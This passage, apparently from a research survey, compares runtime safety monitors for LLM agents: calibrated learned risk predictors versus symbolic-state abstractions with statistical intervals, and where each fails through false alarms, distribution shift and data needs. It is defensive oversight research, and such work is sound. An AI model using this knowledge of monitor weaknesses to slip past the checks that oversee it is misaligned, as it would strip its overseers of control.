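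The condition is hard to meet. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that an agent's earlier decisions change which situations it faces later, and that whether a step was correct may depend on how the task ends. One remedy is to calibrate on whole sequences of steps, as Seo and colleagues did for UNISafe and *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) does for a robot whose vision-language model judges imagined outcomes. Another is to drop the condition, as adaptive conformal inference and *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) do, but their methods control risk only in the long run.

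Calibration also cannot make a weak signal useful. Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful, and a monitor catches 90% of harmful actions but flags 5% of harmless ones. About 98% of its alarms will be false. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* cites a monitor called PrefixGuard as evidence that a score can rank risky runs well without giving usable alerts at a low false-alarm rate.

### Better abstractions or better predictors

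One view is that researchers should find better symbolic states, which would make intervals and PAC bounds available. ProbGuard already collects the counts needed to compute intervals. In the fork example, one transition occurred 31 times in 184, which gives a point estimate of 17% and a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval of about 12% to 23%. Designers may not have to write every state by hand, since *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) extracts compact state machines from traces in milliseconds and uses them to predict failures and stop runs early. Once the model has intervals, *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* offers a way to check rules about the order of events. The check becomes harder when an interval includes zero, which will be common if nobody knows whether an unseen transition is possible.

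This approach needs a lot of data. Even after 30 traces without an unsafe event, a worst-case veto with a 5% limit would block the agent.

The other view is that no short list of symbols can describe the internet or a phone full of apps, so designers should improve learned predictors and let them abstain. Learned predictors can assess situations that no designer anticipated, but their guarantees hold only on average and depend on the calibration data. LawZero's predictor also fits this view, though it would estimate a posterior probability of harm.

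Researchers could test an abstraction on incidents that occur after the designer has fixed its predicates. The predicates are good enough if the symbolic states still separate most of the dangerous situations from the harmless ones. They could also check whether the risk in a symbolic state depends on how the agent got there, and whether intervals learned from one version of an agent still hold for the next.

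The case for learned predictors would be stronger if they caught most harmful actions many steps ahead, with few false alarms, on apps and attacks absent from the calibration data. If the predictions are responsible for their advantage, it should disappear when researchers replace the predictions with irrelevant text and compare agents that complete the same share of tasks. ProbGuard, ReGuard and SeerGuard were tested on different tasks, so their published figures cannot show whether learned predictors are better. A fair test would run both kinds of veto on the same agent, with thresholds set so that it completes the same number of harmless tasks under each.
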